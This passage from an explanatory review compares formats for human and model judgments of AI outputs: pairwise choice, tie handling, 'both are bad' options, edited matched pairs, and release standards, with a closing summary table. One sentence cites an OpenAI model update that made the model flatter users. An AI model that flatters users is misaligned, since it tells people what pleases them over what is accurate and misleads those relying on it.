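Model judges may not use a "both are bad" button when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on selection problems with a "none of the above" option. None of the models chose it when a listed option was correct. When no listed option was correct, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 3%. The problems did not involve judging AI answers, but a developer who gives a model judge such a button should first test the judge on pairs in which both answers are known to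 be bad.

The button also doesn't record what was wrong. Asking raters to name the fault would make a rejection much more useful, though they still couldn't reject an output for a fault they hadn't noticed.

#### Choosing pairs that differ in the right way

If almost every answer lacks a safety warning, a developer will learn little from randomly chosen pairs about how much the warning matters. The developer can instead add a warning to one copy of an answer and ask raters to compare it with the original. Tripathi and colleagues used such edits to test how style affects model judges, but no comparable study seems to have tested whether they help people notice omissions.

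Sorting existing pairs by how they differ takes less work. When the documents provided contain the information needed, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* compares two answers on four criteria in a fixed order: whether each answer attempts the question, is supported by the documents, is correct, and is complete. The first criterion on which the answers differ decides the winner, and the dataset records that criterion. A developer can then see whether the data contain enough pairs decided by completeness, for example. But two answers that differ in their support from the documents may also differ in completeness, so the label doesn't isolate one attribute as an edited copy does.

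Matched pairs carry the risk that Sunstein describes. A rater who sees two answers that differ only in a warning will notice the warning and may exaggerate its importance. The comparison can show which version raters prefer, but to find out whether the warning changes what users do, a developer would have to show each version to different users.

### Matching the format to the purpose

The evidence favors comparison for ranking models. On Arena, "both are bad" votes became more common throughout 2024, but when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the year as at the beginning. Comparison also works well with model judges when neither answer is deceptive. On 358 ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues found that comparison was more accurate than scoring for all four OpenAI judges, even though the scores were fine-grained enough that they rarely tied. GPT-4o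 got 93.9% right by comparing and 90.2% by scoring.

A developer who only wants the order of the models may be able to drop ties, but one who wants to know how far apart the models are should keep them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) suggests that ties often reflect an easy or objective question rather than two equally good models. Ignoring them when updating the models' ratings made predictions of votes 1% to 3% more accurate in relative terms. However, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds that ties are more common when two models are closely matched, and warns that dropping them makes models look easier to tell apart than they are.

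Deciding whether to release a model requires an absolute standard, because a new model can beat the old one and still be unsafe. Comparing the two still helps show what has become worse. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users also shows why users' approval shouldn't outweigh specialists' concerns, whether users compared responses or rated them one at a time.

| Purpose | Suggested format | Strength of evidence |
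|---|---|---|
| Ranking models by what people prefer | Side-by-side choices, with ties and rejections recorded | Moderate. Arena's relative verdicts were stable in 2024, but a stable preference can still favor style over accuracy. |
| Finding faults | Error marking with a rubric and a source to check against, followed by a second pass; a second output where contradictions are likely | Moderate for the second pass, from professional translators. Mixed for showing several outputs at once. |
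| Deciding on release | Verdicts on single outputs against a fixed standard, with unchanged reference outputs in each batch; separate checks of truth and safety; comparison with the current model | Weak. The case rests on reasoning and on OpenAI's experience, with no experiment comparing release procedures. |
| Collecting training data | Choices and a score for each output, with an option to reject them all; some scores from people who saw only one output | Moderate for combining scores with choices. Weak for the reject option, which has only a simulation behind it, and for adding separate scores. |
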